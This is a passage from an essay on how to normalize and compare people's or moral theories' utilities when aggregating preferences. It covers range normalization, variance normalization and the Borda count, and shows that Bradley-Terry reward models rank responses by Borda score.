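When only two options are available, each person's better option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the rule becomes a majority vote. B beats A 70 to 30, C beats B 70 to 30, and A beats C 60 to 40. An operator who tested one change of default at a time could go from A to B to C and back to A, with at least 60 users in favor of every step. Any narrow rule based on a statistic of the utilities has this problem, because with two options it can only reflect which one each person prefers. When all three options are available, C wins with a total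 of 55, against 50 for B and 45 for A, but C loses to A if B is removed.

The other objection, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider more important, is that narrow normalization treats every decision as equally important to everyone. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but a narrow rule gives both theories the same stakes. If the operator had to choose a typeface as well as a default for serious diagnoses, Dana's preference would count as much on the typeface as on the diagnosis. The only exception is complete indifference, which counts as 0 for every option, so a preference keeps its full weight however faint it becomes and loses all of it only when it disappears.

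Broad normalization avoids both problems because each person's scale stays the same from one decision to the next, but it requires a list of every option that might arise. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would use the average range across the sets of options a person might face, weighted by how likely each set was before the person had any evidence. They admit that people will often have little idea where an option falls on such a scale, but reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, which is separate from providing a usable procedure. That reply is reasonable in moral theory, but an operator needs the procedure.

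Whoever writes the list also has a lot of control over the result. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case can justify almost any choice, so they recommend using only the menu or the whole setting. This limits the planner's discretion, but someone still has to decide what the whole setting is for an AI assistant.

### Options that nobody would choose

Under this method, an option that everyone ranks last can decide which of the others wins. Suppose Dana's and Omar's scores add up to 1 for "ask first" and 1 for "state at once", so the two options tie. The operator then adds a third option, in which the assistant ends the conversation, and both of them rank it last. If Dana's utility for it is −5 and Omar's is −17, asking first wins by 1.9 to 1.5. If hers is −45 and his is −1, stating at once wins by the same margin.

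Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) write in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" in 1951 because adding or removing such options can change its result. They add that Dhillon and Mertens had to assume a "universal" set large enough to include each person's best and worst options. Gonczarowski and Segev's own rule assigns 0 to each person's worst *undominated* option and 1 to their best undominated option. An option is dominated if some other option or lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Ending the conversation is dominated, so it would no longer affect Dana's or Omar's scale.

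This removes the oddity, but it can also remove information about strength of preference. Gonczarowski and Segev's rule still gives the right result in the kindergarten case if the four extra options are in the set, since each gives the survivors 1,001 toys, one more than they get under y. But if the survivors got only 1,000, y would dominate all four options, the rule would ignore them, and x would win by 4 to 1. Whether the planner lets the fifth child die would then depend on one toy in situations that aren't available. The rule also lets undominated losing options affect the result. In the example with a hundred people, B is undominated because thirty of them like it best, and removing it still changes the winner from C to A.

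Arrow's complaint seems weaker than it first appears. It is reasonable to gauge how much Omar cares about something by asking how much he would hate an option that nobody will choose. But range normalization relies on a single option for this comparison, the worst one, so one extreme entry on the list can shrink all his other preferences.

### Is there any other way to compare?

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman (1995) argues that range normalization is the only correct comparison if a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of their preferences. On that view, utility shows only how far up a person's ranking the actual world is. If Dana and Omar both get their worst options, neither one's preferences are satisfied at all. To say that Dana's worst is lower than Omar's, one would need to consider something besides preference satisfaction, such as how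 she feels.

Hausman supports setting everyone's best and worst options equal with a case in which preferences change. Suppose Dana and Omar are both at the bottom of their rankings, and Dana's preferences then become identical to Omar's while her welfare stays the same. The two must now be equally well off. Since Dana's welfare didn't change, they must have been equally well off before too. The same reasoning applies at the top. For options in between, Hausman uses their distance from the bottom as a proportion of the distance from bottom to top. This requires utilities to have an upper and a lower bound, because without them every option is infinitely far from both ends.

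None of this relies on fairness, which is the usual reason for adopting the rule. The argument also requires a broad reference set, since the scale covers everything the person has ever conceived of. As a result, someone who is good at imagining bliss is ranked as worse off than someone who isn't, even if their lives are the same. Hausman accepts that such comparisons are implausible and takes this as a reason to reject the preference-satisfaction view of welfare. An operator who cites him in support of range normalization is therefore using only part of an argument against the view of welfare that the method rests on.

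Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that it is "clearly not the case" that only one rule is available, and they describe several others based on different statistics. But Hausman could agree that other formulas exist and still deny that they measure how far anyone's preferences are satisfied. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mostly defend the alternatives as ways to give people or theories equal influence, which is a different aim. Their reply therefore rebuts the claim that no other rule could serve for making group decisions, but it doesn't show what is wrong with Hausman's argument about welfare. Weintraub challenges that argument directly in a 1996 reply, also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. She also contends that if a conception of welfare must permit ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible conceptions would have trouble meeting that requirement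 too.

Sen doubted that the rule was even especially fair. In a 1970 passage quoted by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, he notes that it would be just as symmetrical to give each person's worst option 0 and make the utilities of all their options add up to 1. The two rules can pick different winners. Take five people like Dana and nine like Omar, with the three defaults from the start of this section. Range normalization gives "ask first" 9.5 and "state at once" 9. Sen's alternative divides each Dana's utilities by 1.9 and each Omar's by 1.5, so "state at once" wins by about 6 to 5.6.

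Still, one of two equally simple rules can be better than the other. Suppose one person likes three options equally and hates a fourth, while another hates three equally and likes the fourth. Their preferences are mirror images, so it is hard to see why one person's should count for more. Range normalization gives both people a gap of 1 between the options they like and the options they hate. Sen's alternative gives the second person a gap of 1 and the first a gap of a third. Sen is right that symmetry alone doesn't single out range normalization, but cases like this can rule out some of its competitors.

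### Views that sort options into two classes

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer their own example that counts against range normalization. Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that lying is always wrong, and 99% in a version of utilitarianism on which value can't rise above that of ten billion happy lives or fall below that of ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

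With a broad reference set, lying scores 0 and not lying scores 1 on the absolutist theory. On the utilitarian theory, the value of twenty billion lives has to fit between 0 and 1. If Sophie's family has four members and each life counts equally, saving them is worth 4 divided by 20 billion, or 0.0000000002. Weighted by her credences, the case against lying is 0.01 and the case for it is about 0.0000000002, so she should tell the murderer the truth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that she should do so even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%. On these figures, the case against lying would still be about fifty times stronger than the case for it.

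The absolutist theory has so much influence because it places every option near the top or bottom of its scale, so any decision that involves a lie spans its whole range. Most of the utilitarian theory's range covers outcomes that Sophie will almost certainly never face, so it has almost no influence on ordinary decisions. The narrow version would avoid this result, since both theories would have a gap of 1 and lying would win by 0.99 to 0.01. Sophie's case is therefore a problem for the broad version, which was supposed to be the better one.

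The same thing can happen with people. Suppose one of the medical assistant's hundred users considers every response either acceptable or unacceptable, and finds unrequested survival figures unacceptable. Her gap between asking and stating is 1. If each of the other ninety-nine has a gap of less than 0.01 in the other direction, because they can imagine far better and far worse responses, she outvotes them all. Range normalization doesn't give her a fixed amount of weight to divide among decisions, so she can bring the same full weight to every later decision that involves her concern. This weakens the defense that someone with a single concern is entitled to put all her weight on it.

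### Strategic scoring

People have the strongest incentive to exaggerate when an operator adds up raw utilities. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, gives the example of dividing items between people to maximize total reported utility, where whoever reports the highest number for every item receives everything. Normalization limits how much people can exaggerate. With range normalization, nobody can claim a gap of more than 1 between any two options.

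People can still gain by exaggerating within that limit. Suppose the five people like Dana and the nine like Omar vote by giving each option a score from 0 to 1. If they score honestly, "ask first" gets 9.5, "state at once" gets 9, and the referral gets 4.5. Each of the nine gives "ask first" a score of 0.5. If two of them lower that score to 0, the total for "ask first" falls to 8.5 and their favorite, "state at once", wins.

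The five cannot respond, because they already give "ask first" 1 and "state at once" 0. If all nine lower their scores, the result is 9 to 5, the same as in a majority vote. A score adds to the total in direct proportion, so a voter who gains by moving it a little can usually do at least as well by moving it all the way. Once everyone does this with the two leading options, the totals no longer reflect strength of preference.

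A broad reference set doesn't prevent this kind of exaggeration, but it changes the form. Omar's honest utility for having the assistant end the conversation might be −17, which makes the gap between stating and asking 0.1 of his range. If he says it is only −1, the gap becomes 0.5. He has multiplied his influence by five by claiming to mind the worst option less than he does.

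## Setting everyone's spread equal

*Variance normalization* rescales each person's utilities so that they all have the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the utilities from their mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, and the rescaled utility of an option x is

z(x) = (u(x) − mean) / standard deviation.

Unlike range normalization, this rule calculates each person's unit from all the options on the list. Dana's utilities for asking first, stating at once and referring are 5, 0 and 4.5. Their mean is 3.167, and their squared distances from it average 5.06, so her standard deviation is about 2.25. Omar's utilities are 1, 3 and −1, with a standard deviation of about 1.63. Dividing by the standard deviations makes the gap between asking and stating 5/2.25, or 2.22, for Dana and 2/1.63, or 1.22, for Omar.

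With range normalization, those gaps were 1 and 0.5. The difference between the two rules is small here, but it can change the result. With ten people like Dana and nineteen like Omar, asking wins by 10 to 9.5 under range normalization, and stating wins by about 23.3 to 22.2 under variance normalization. Variance normalization gives Dana less weight relative to Omar because two of her three options are close together at the top of her range, which makes her standard deviation large for that range, while Omar's options are evenly spaced.

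### Uncertainty between moral theories

The main argument for this rule comes from the study of moral uncertainty, where maximizing expected choice-worthiness (the credence-weighted total) requires a common unit for different theories. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses the example of utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that gains in well-being matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Prioritarianism could be utilitarianism with extra concern for the worse off or with less concern for the better off. Both descriptions fit the same ranking of options, but the first makes the stakes higher.

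The two theories agree that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but if a life is used as the common unit, the exchange rate between the theories can depend on which life is chosen. Suppose that on the prioritarian theory, the value of a life is the square root of its well-being. A life with well-being of 100 then counts as 10, and a life with well-being of 4 counts as 2. One prioritarian unit equals ten utilitarian units if the theories are assumed to agree about the first life, but only two if they are assumed to agree about the second.

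In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show how a careless choice of unit can leave a theory with almost no influence. Suppose someone is unsure whether to maximize total or average well-being and assumes that the two theories have equal stakes in a world with one inhabitant. In a world of billions, the total view then has far more at stake and determines almost every decision about population, even if the person thinks the average view is much more likely to be right. If the person instead assumes equal stakes in a world with 10^100 inhabitants, the average view determines almost every such decision.

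Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose to avoid this with a principle of *equal say*, which requires theories with equal credence to have the same influence on decisions. An obvious objection is that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and that a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They use it more modestly, to limit the influence of theories with enormous stakes and to choose a scale when there is no true comparison to discover.

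### Four shapes of theory

Their informal argument uses four kinds of theory, which differ in how they distribute options between best and worst. The following versions each have ten options, scored from 0 to 1:

- A bipolar theory has five options at 0 and five at 1. An example is the view that violating rights is impermissible and everything else is permissible.
- An outlier theory has one option at 0, one at 1 and eight at 0.5. A theory that ranks outcomes by their value and sets very distant limits on value might look like this.
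- A top-heavy theory has nine options at 1 and one at 0.
- A bottom-heavy theory has nine options at 0 and one at 1.

Each row of the table makes a different statistic equal across the four theories. The entries are the resulting gaps between each theory's best and worst options, relative to the bipolar theory's gap.

| Statistic made equal | Bipolar | Outlier | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
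| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best option minus mean | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Mean minus worst option | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2.24 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Mean absolute difference between two options | 1 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Mean distance from the median | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested the statistic in the second row when he asked why anyone should prefer the range. The third row is equivalent to Sen's alternative if everyone has the same number of options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both because top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories are mirror images and should have equal scales.

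They reject range normalization because it gives bipolar theories too much influence. Ten options form 45 pairs, and the bipolar theory has a gap of 1 in 25 of them, while the outlier theory has a gap that large in only one. This is why an absolutist theory with 1% credence could decide whether Sophie lied to the murderer.

The last three rows all reduce the bipolar theory's scale compared with the outlier theory's. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have no clear intuition about which one reduces it by the right amount, and they admit that these rules may do badly in other cases.

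How much variance normalization helps depends on how rare the extreme options are. If a share q of the outlier theory's options are extreme (0.2 in the table) and the rest are in the middle, the outlier theory's scale is 1/√q times the bipolar theory's. To reverse the verdict in Sophie's case, this factor would have to be about 50 million, so no more than about one option in 2.5 quadrillion could be extreme. That may be realistic, since hardly anyone can create or prevent ten billion lives of agony. But then the rule gives the right answer only if someone has already assigned small enough probabilities to such options.

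### Equal distance from indifference

Someone who is indifferent between all the options adds the same amount to every option's total, so they have no influence on the result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore measure a theory's influence by how far its normalized scores are from indifference. They compare making this distance equal for every theory to giving each one the same amount of credit to spend on moving away from indifference.

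With two options, one can draw this on a graph, with the first option's score on one axis and the second option's on the other. Complete indifference is the diagonal line where the scores are equal, and a theory's say is its distance from that line. With n options the graph has n dimensions, but the idea is the same. If distance has its ordinary, Euclidean meaning, finding the nearest point of indifference means finding the number a that minimizes

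(u₁ − a)² + (u₂ − a)² + … + (uₙ − a)².

The distance is smallest when a equals the mean. It is then the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the mean, which is √n times the standard deviation. So if everyone has the same distance over the same list of options, everyone also has the same variance.

Other measures of distance lead to other rules. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the nearest point of indifference is the median, and the rule equalizes the mean distance from the median. If distance is the largest single difference, the nearest point is halfway between best and worst. The distance is then half the range, so the rule equalizes the range. The table applies all three rules to Dana and Omar.

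| Measure of distance | Nearest point of indifference for Dana | Dana's distance | Omar's distance | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.17 for every option | 3.89 | 2.83 | Variance normalization |
| Sum of absolute differences | 4.5 for every option | 5 | 4 | Equal mean distance from the median |
| Largest difference | 2.5 for every option | 2.5 | 2 | Range normalization |

In its proof, *Statistical normalization methods* calls the Euclidean distance the standard deviation, leaving out the factor of √n. This is harmless if everyone's list has the same length. But the paper recommends averaging over a broad reference set of decisions, which can have different numbers of options. Suppose half of the medical assistant's decisions have two options and half have eight. Dana cares only about the two-option decisions and Omar only about the eight-option ones, and each has a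 standard deviation of 1 in the decisions they care about. Equalizing their average variance gives them the same scale, but equalizing their average distance gives Omar half of Dana's scale, because his distance is √8 and hers is √2.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove which rule follows from each measure of distance, but don't prove that any measure is the right one. They say that Euclidean distance is "not obviously correct" and that the choice may come down to mathematical taste. There are also infinitely many other distances of the same general type. They point out in favor of Euclidean distance that it alone treats every direction in the space equally.

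Treating every direction equally is useful in geometry, but I know of no reason why giving people or theories equal influence should depend on it. All three measures already treat the options alike, since relabeling them doesn't change the distances. Treating every direction equally also requires that distances stay the same when the space is rotated, and a rotation can turn a preference about one option into a mixture of preferences about several.

 

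### Equal power to change the decision

The second formal argument borrows from voting power, which is the chance that one vote decides an election if every combination of other votes is equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues adapt this by adding up everyone else's normalized utilities, then asking how likely the winner is to change when they add a tiny amount of weight for one more theory or person.

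Suppose everyone else's total for one option minus their total for another is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 100. A newcomer with a gap of 2 between the options changes the result only if their preferred option was behind by less than 2, which has a 1% chance. A newcomer with a gap of 4 has a 2% chance. The chance of being decisive is proportional to the gap. Averaged over all pairs of options, it is proportional to the newcomer's mean absolute difference, so a rule that gives everyone the same chance must give everyone the same mean absolute difference.

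But deciding a trivial matter is worth less than deciding an important one. The first newcomer has a 1% chance of gaining 2, an expected benefit of 0.02. The second has a 2% chance of gaining 4, an expected benefit of 0.08. Doubling the gap quadruples the expected benefit because the gap affects both the chance of changing the result and the value of changing it. The average expected benefit over all pairs is now proportional to the mean squared difference, and therefore to the variance.

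Measuring these benefits requires a unit, which is what the rule was supposed to provide. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deal with this circularity by requiring that benefits be measured on the same scale used to make decisions. They prove that under this condition, only variance normalization gives everyone the same expected benefit. The result is consistent, but the benefits are equal only in units that the rule creates.

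The theorem also assumes that almost nothing is known about everyone else's preferences. Before anyone's preferences are known, every option must be equally likely to end up in any position in the overall ranking, and the availability of one option must not affect the chance that another is available. An operator usually knows more than this. If nearly all users hate it when the assistant ends the conversation, that option will never come close to winning, so a strong opinion about it gives nobody any real power. Variance normalization still counts those opinions when it sets people's scales.

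Weighting the chance of being decisive by what is at stake is a judgment call, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend it as the more natural reading of voting power. This weighting seems a better reason for squaring the gaps than the geometric argument, because it explains where the square comes from. They tentatively conclude that variance normalization is the best statistical rule because it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each argument.

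### How often each option counts

A mean or a variance depends on how much weight each option has, so changing those weights changes everyone's scale. Variance normalization favored stating the figures at once for the group of ten people like Dana and nineteen like Omar. Suppose the operator splits referral into two options, one by phone and one by letter, and each person values the two equally. Dana's utilities become 5, 0, 4.5 and 4.5, and her standard deviation falls from 2.25 to 2.03. Omar's become 1, 3, −1 and −1, and his rises from 1.63 to 1.66. Asking first now beats stating the figures at once by about 24.6 to 22.9.

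Referral had no chance of winning in either case, and nobody's preferences changed. Range normalization would have given the same result both times, because a duplicate can't change anyone's best or worst utility.

The operator could avoid this by letting the two kinds of referral share the weight of one option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues generalize this with a *measure*, which assigns every possible option a share of the total weight. But someone still has to choose the shares. In the example, stating wins if referral gets a third of the weight, and asking wins if it gets half.

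They propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, which is the set of probabilities the person would assign to facing various options before having any evidence. The person's current probabilities would change with every new piece of information, so scales based on them would change too. Someone might then make a choice knowing they would soon regret it only because the scales had moved.

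People have different priors, so comparing them requires a single prior. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that this is no additional problem. If people disagree about probabilities, a coherent social ranking can't always respect their unanimous preferences anyway, so any method of combining those preferences must use one set of probabilities. This reply is fair, but it only shows that the operator needs a common prior. It doesn't help the operator choose one, and under variance normalization that choice also determines how much each person counts.

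### Clones and irrelevant details

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, compares five rules in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He applies them to policies, which specify what an agent will do in every situation. The table shows three properties he tests.

| Statistic made equal | Same scale if someone's preferences are reversed | Unaffected by duplicate options | Unaffected by irrelevant details |
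|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best option minus mean | No | No | Yes |
| Mean minus worst option | No | No | Yes |
| Mean absolute difference | Yes | No | No |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |

The last column covers facts that a policy could respond to but that nobody cares about. Suppose half of the assistant's conversations are about diagnoses, which only Dana cares about, and half are about appointments, which only Omar cares about. A policy chooses one response for each kind of conversation, and all policies have equal weight. The operator then adds policies whose response to a diagnosis conversation depends on whether the conversation starts in an odd or an even minute.

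Nobody cares about the minute, but the additional policies give Dana a mixture of better and worse responses, so her utilities are closer to the mean. Her standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, so the rule raises her scale by 41%, while Omar's stays the same. Range normalization avoids this because Dana's best policy still always gives her the best response, and her worst policy still always gives her the worst.

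In *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, Armstrong distinguishes a weak requirement about irrelevant details from a strong one. The weak requirement covers cases where the irrelevant detail is the only thing that can vary. Variance normalization meets this requirement because everyone's standard deviation falls by the same factor in those cases. Variance normalization fails the strong requirement, which covers cases like Dana's and Omar's, where other things can vary too.

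Armstrong considers this failure "a big worry" because no one can list every irrelevant fact about the world. He concludes that range normalization has the best formal properties, although he is not sure why the worst possible outcome should matter and suspects that it invites extortion.

One reply is that these failures come from giving every policy equal weight. A commenter on Armstrong's post argues that policies have internal structure, so there is no good reason to treat them as interchangeable. The commenter also objects that adding impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad under one theory should not shift influence between theories. That objection applies most directly to range normalization.

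Another commenter points out that variance is easy to estimate from a sample. This is an advantage for an AI system, whose possible outputs are too numerous to list. An operator can estimate Dana's variance from a few hundred random responses, but the worst possible response will almost certainly not be among them. However, the sampling method then serves as the measure over options. If the operator samples from the assistant's own responses, retraining the assistant will change everyone's scale.

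Armstrong later proposed a rule that doesn't count options, in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019). The rule equalizes the difference in utility between each person's favorite option and a lottery in which a randomly chosen person gets their favorite. Duplicate options have no effect because the lottery selects from people rather than options.

Armstrong suspects that the rule double-counts large groups, and the example shows that it does. With ten people like Dana and nineteen like Omar, the lottery gives Omar his favorite with probability 19/29. He is already close to getting what he wants, so the rule enlarges his scale. His group benefits from both the larger scale and its larger numbers, so it outweighs Dana's by 361 to 100, or 19² to 10². Their original gaps between asking and stating cancel out, so the result would be the same if Dana cared a hundred times more.

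### Criticism from the study of moral uncertainty

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalization can recommend a plan that is worse according to every theory the person finds credible. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and expects to read an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 60%. They don't know which one it will favor. In either case, they will then face a choice between two options, with these values:

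| | On the favored theory | On the other theory |
|---|---|---|
| Go up | 5 | 1 |
| Go down | 4 | 4 |

If the reference set contains only these two options, the two theories' gaps become the same size, and the person follows the favored theory by going up. If the first theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favoring it, so before reading the argument, the person can calculate that this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. Always going down would be worth 4. The same figures apply if the second theory is true.

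This is a strong objection to a narrow reference set, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject for other reasons. With a broad set, each theory keeps the same scale in both choices. If the two theories have equal scales, going up has a weighted gain of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and a weighted loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the person goes down, as they should.

Gustafsson has separate objections to the broad version. On some theories, such as total utilitarianism, there is no limit to how good or bad an option can be, so the variance over all possible options is undefined. A probability measure can solve this if very large values are improbable enough. But Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a person should do now depends on the probabilities they started out with. He also cites Pivato (2022), who complains in a review of *Moral Uncertainty* that the book doesn't justify its measure.

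Gustafsson adds that weighting the options with a measure doesn't fully solve the problem of duplicates. If one option splits into two more specific versions, they can share its weight. But if a second option of equal value becomes available, the two together have more weight than the first had alone, and the scales can change. Here he is objecting to calculating the variance over the available options, even with weights.

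These criticisms don't show that another normalization would do better. Gustafsson's argument about plans applies equally to range normalization and to rules based on rank. He also argues that any approach without real comparisons between theories faces a similar problem.

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, also thinks that the general methods of comparing theories have apparently fatal flaws. He proposes comparing only theories that share principles strong enough to provide a common unit. His dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk*, develops the underlying idea that comparisons should be based on the theories' claims and the reasons for them. Variance normalization instead uses only the distribution of each theory's scores.

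*Statistical normalization methods* describes someone who is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism and has 0.0001% credence in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. The natural way to compare the theories by their content is to assume that they agree about the value of saving a life. On that assumption, the 0.0001% credence is enough to rule out almost every lie, including one that would save billions of people. Variance normalization can prevent this, but only by setting aside the one judgment that the two theories appear to share.

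## Using rank in place of strength

Range and variance normalization both need a number for every option, but an operator often has only rankings. The *Borda count*, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, needs only rankings. Each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most total points wins. Dana ranks asking first, then the referral, then stating at once. Omar ranks stating first, then asking, then the referral.

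| | Ask first | State at once | Refer to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Omar | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

Halving these points gives the earlier range-normalized utilities, except that Dana's referral drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Omar's numbers don't change because his utilities were already evenly spaced. Anyone who ranks three options without ties gives them 2, 1 and 0 points, so everyone has the same range and the same variance. The two rules therefore give the same comparisons, but only because the count treats all neighboring options as equally far apart.

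### How a ranking comes to imply strength

A ranking doesn't record how strongly a person prefers one option to another, so the Borda count measures the gap between two options as one more than the number of listed options the person ranks between them. If the medical assistant's hundred users rank only asking and stating, every gap is 1 and stating wins by 90 to 10, as in a majority vote. Suppose instead that the list is longer. The ninety rank asking immediately below stating, while the ten rank asking above stating with nine other options in between. Each of the ten then has a gap of 10, and asking wins by 100 to 90. With eight options in between, the result would be a tie.

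This is a guess about strength, and sometimes a decent one, because more of the other options usually fall between two that a person sees as far apart. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, make the guess precise by proving that the Borda count replaces each utility with its percentile among the same person's utilities for all the options, then averages the percentiles across people.

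If the options are spread evenly over everyone's range, the percentiles match range-normalized utilities and the two rules agree. If the utilities follow a normal distribution, moving from the mean to one standard deviation above it adds 34 percentile points, while moving from two standard deviations to three adds only about 2. Very strong likes and dislikes then count for less than they would in a sum of utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this can be good or bad, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

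The guess is bad when many options are crowded into one part of the list for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. It also leaves out Dana's preferences between lotteries, because she would give the same ranking if the referral were worth 0.1 to her instead of 0.9.

### Moral theories that only rank

Some moral theories may only rank options. *Moral Uncertainty* uses Kant's theory as its example. On that theory, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. But according to the book, one can't compare the sizes of these two differences, even roughly. Lotteries can't be used to measure them either, because Kant's theory violates a condition of expected utility theory, which is that for any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

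Critics such as James Hudson and Edward Gracely had concluded that hedging between theories without a common unit is impossible or meaningless. William MacAskill's 2016 article "Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem" answers them by treating theories as voters. Voting rules were made for people whose preferences are known only as rankings, so they can also combine theories that only rank. Each theory's vote has a weight equal to the credence in it. Suppose someone's credence is divided as follows:

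| Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | C | B | A |
| 25% | B | C | A |

The credence-weighted Borda count picks B, which no theory ranks last. B gets 1.25 points, C gets 0.95 and A gets 0.8. Two other rules, following the most credible theory and choosing the option most likely to be best, both pick A, which has a 60% probability of being the worst option.

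A Condorcet method, which always picks an option that beats each of the others head to head if there is one, would also choose B. MacAskill objects that under such methods, raising one's credence in a theory can make the verdict worse by that theory's own ranking. The Borda count avoids this because a theory that ranks A above B always adds points to A's lead over B, so giving the theory more weight can't eliminate a lead A already has.

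MacAskill recommends the rule only where nothing better is available. In a passage from his thesis quoted in the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, he says that the right rule depends on what kind of information the theories provide. An operator who knows how people choose between lotteries has more information than a ranking, and his argument gives no reason to discard it.

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda count turns ordinal theories into cardinal ones. Giving Kant's three wrongs (murder, lying and failing to help) 0, 1 and 2 points treats the two steps between them as equal, though the theory was supposed not to support that comparison. One could reply that the points measure only the theory's influence on the decision, not how much worse it considers one wrong than another. But the theory then has twice as much influence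 on a choice between murder and failing to help as on a choice between murder and lying, and its ranking alone doesn't justify that ratio.

Tarsney's other objection is that scores depend on how options are counted. If someone divides lying into lying aloud and lying in writing, murder falls another point behind failing to help. MacAskill's solution is a measure over options, as in variance normalization. Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would keep irrelevant facts about the situation from affecting the verdict.

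*Moral Uncertainty* also raises the problem of Contraction Consistency, the requirement that removing an option that wasn't chosen should not change the choice. Ten people like Dana and nineteen like Omar give asking 39 points, stating 38 and the referral 10, so asking wins. If the operator drops the referral, stating wins by 19 to 10. Range normalization over a narrow reference set has the same fault.

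Tarsney prefers a Condorcet method called the McKelvey uncovered set. Roughly, it rejects an option only if another option beats it head to head and does at least as well against every other option. Exact duplicates don't affect the head-to-head results, but the method often fails to reject all but one option. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it rejects none of them. Unlike the Borda count, it doesn't give even a rough estimate of strength, because it ignores how many options someone ranks between two others. That loses nothing if a theory has no strengths to estimate, but people like Dana do have them.

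### What a reward model computes

Developers who train reward models mostly use the Borda count without having chosen it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, state this as a theorem for a single prompt. If a Bradley-Terry model can give each response any score, the best-fitting scores rank the responses exactly by Borda score. The Borda score of a response y is the average of P(y ≻ z) over candidate responses z, where P(y ≻ z) is the share of the population that prefers y to z and the candidates are drawn in the same way as the responses that people compare. When every candidate is equally likely, this puts responses in the same order as counting points.

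The proof is short. Write d for the score gap r(y) − r(z), and σ(d) for the share that the Bradley-Terry formula, 1/(1 + exp(−d)), predicts will prefer y. If the true share is P, fitting minimizes the average over all pairs of

−P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log(1 − σ(d)).

The derivative of this expression with respect to d is σ(d) − P, the predicted share minus the true one. Raising r(y) raises d in every comparison that involves y. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) can improve the total, so the errors in y's comparisons must average out to zero:

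average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z) = Borda(y).

Let f(t) be the average over z of σ(t − r(z)), which is the win rate the model would predict for a response with score t. The function f is the same for all responses and always increases with t. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

The errors cancel only on average, so the model can be badly wrong about a particular pair. Fitting it to the ten people like Dana and nineteen like Omar gives scores of about 1.60 for asking, 1.54 for stating and 0 for the referral.

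| Comparison | Actual share | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Asking over stating | 34% | 51% |
| Asking over the referral | 100% | 83% |
| Stating over the referral | 66% | 82% |

Nearly two thirds of the group prefer stating to asking, but the model scores asking higher because everyone prefers it to the referral. The theorem also explains the earlier example, in which an annotator picked A over B 52.5% of the time but the fitted scores put B first because B had the higher average win rate.

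Further training can then magnify a small lead. In the idealized case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training an AI system on the scores multiplies the probability of each response by exp(βr), up to a common factor, where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favors higher scores. Asking and stating differ by one point in the Borda count and by 0.054 in score. With β at 50, that gap in score multiplies the odds of asking over stating by about 15.

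Ernst Zermelo published the equation at the center of the proof in a 1929 paper on tournament results, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

The theorem assumes that data are unlimited, so the true share is known for every pair, and that each response's score can be set independently. In practice, most pairs are never compared, and a single set of parameters produces all the scores. Halpern and colleagues report that this restriction can break unanimity. If scores are a weighted sum of a response's features, a response that everyone prefers can get the lower score. The weights that best fit the bulk of the comparisons may get this pair wrong, and correcting it would worsen the fit to the others.

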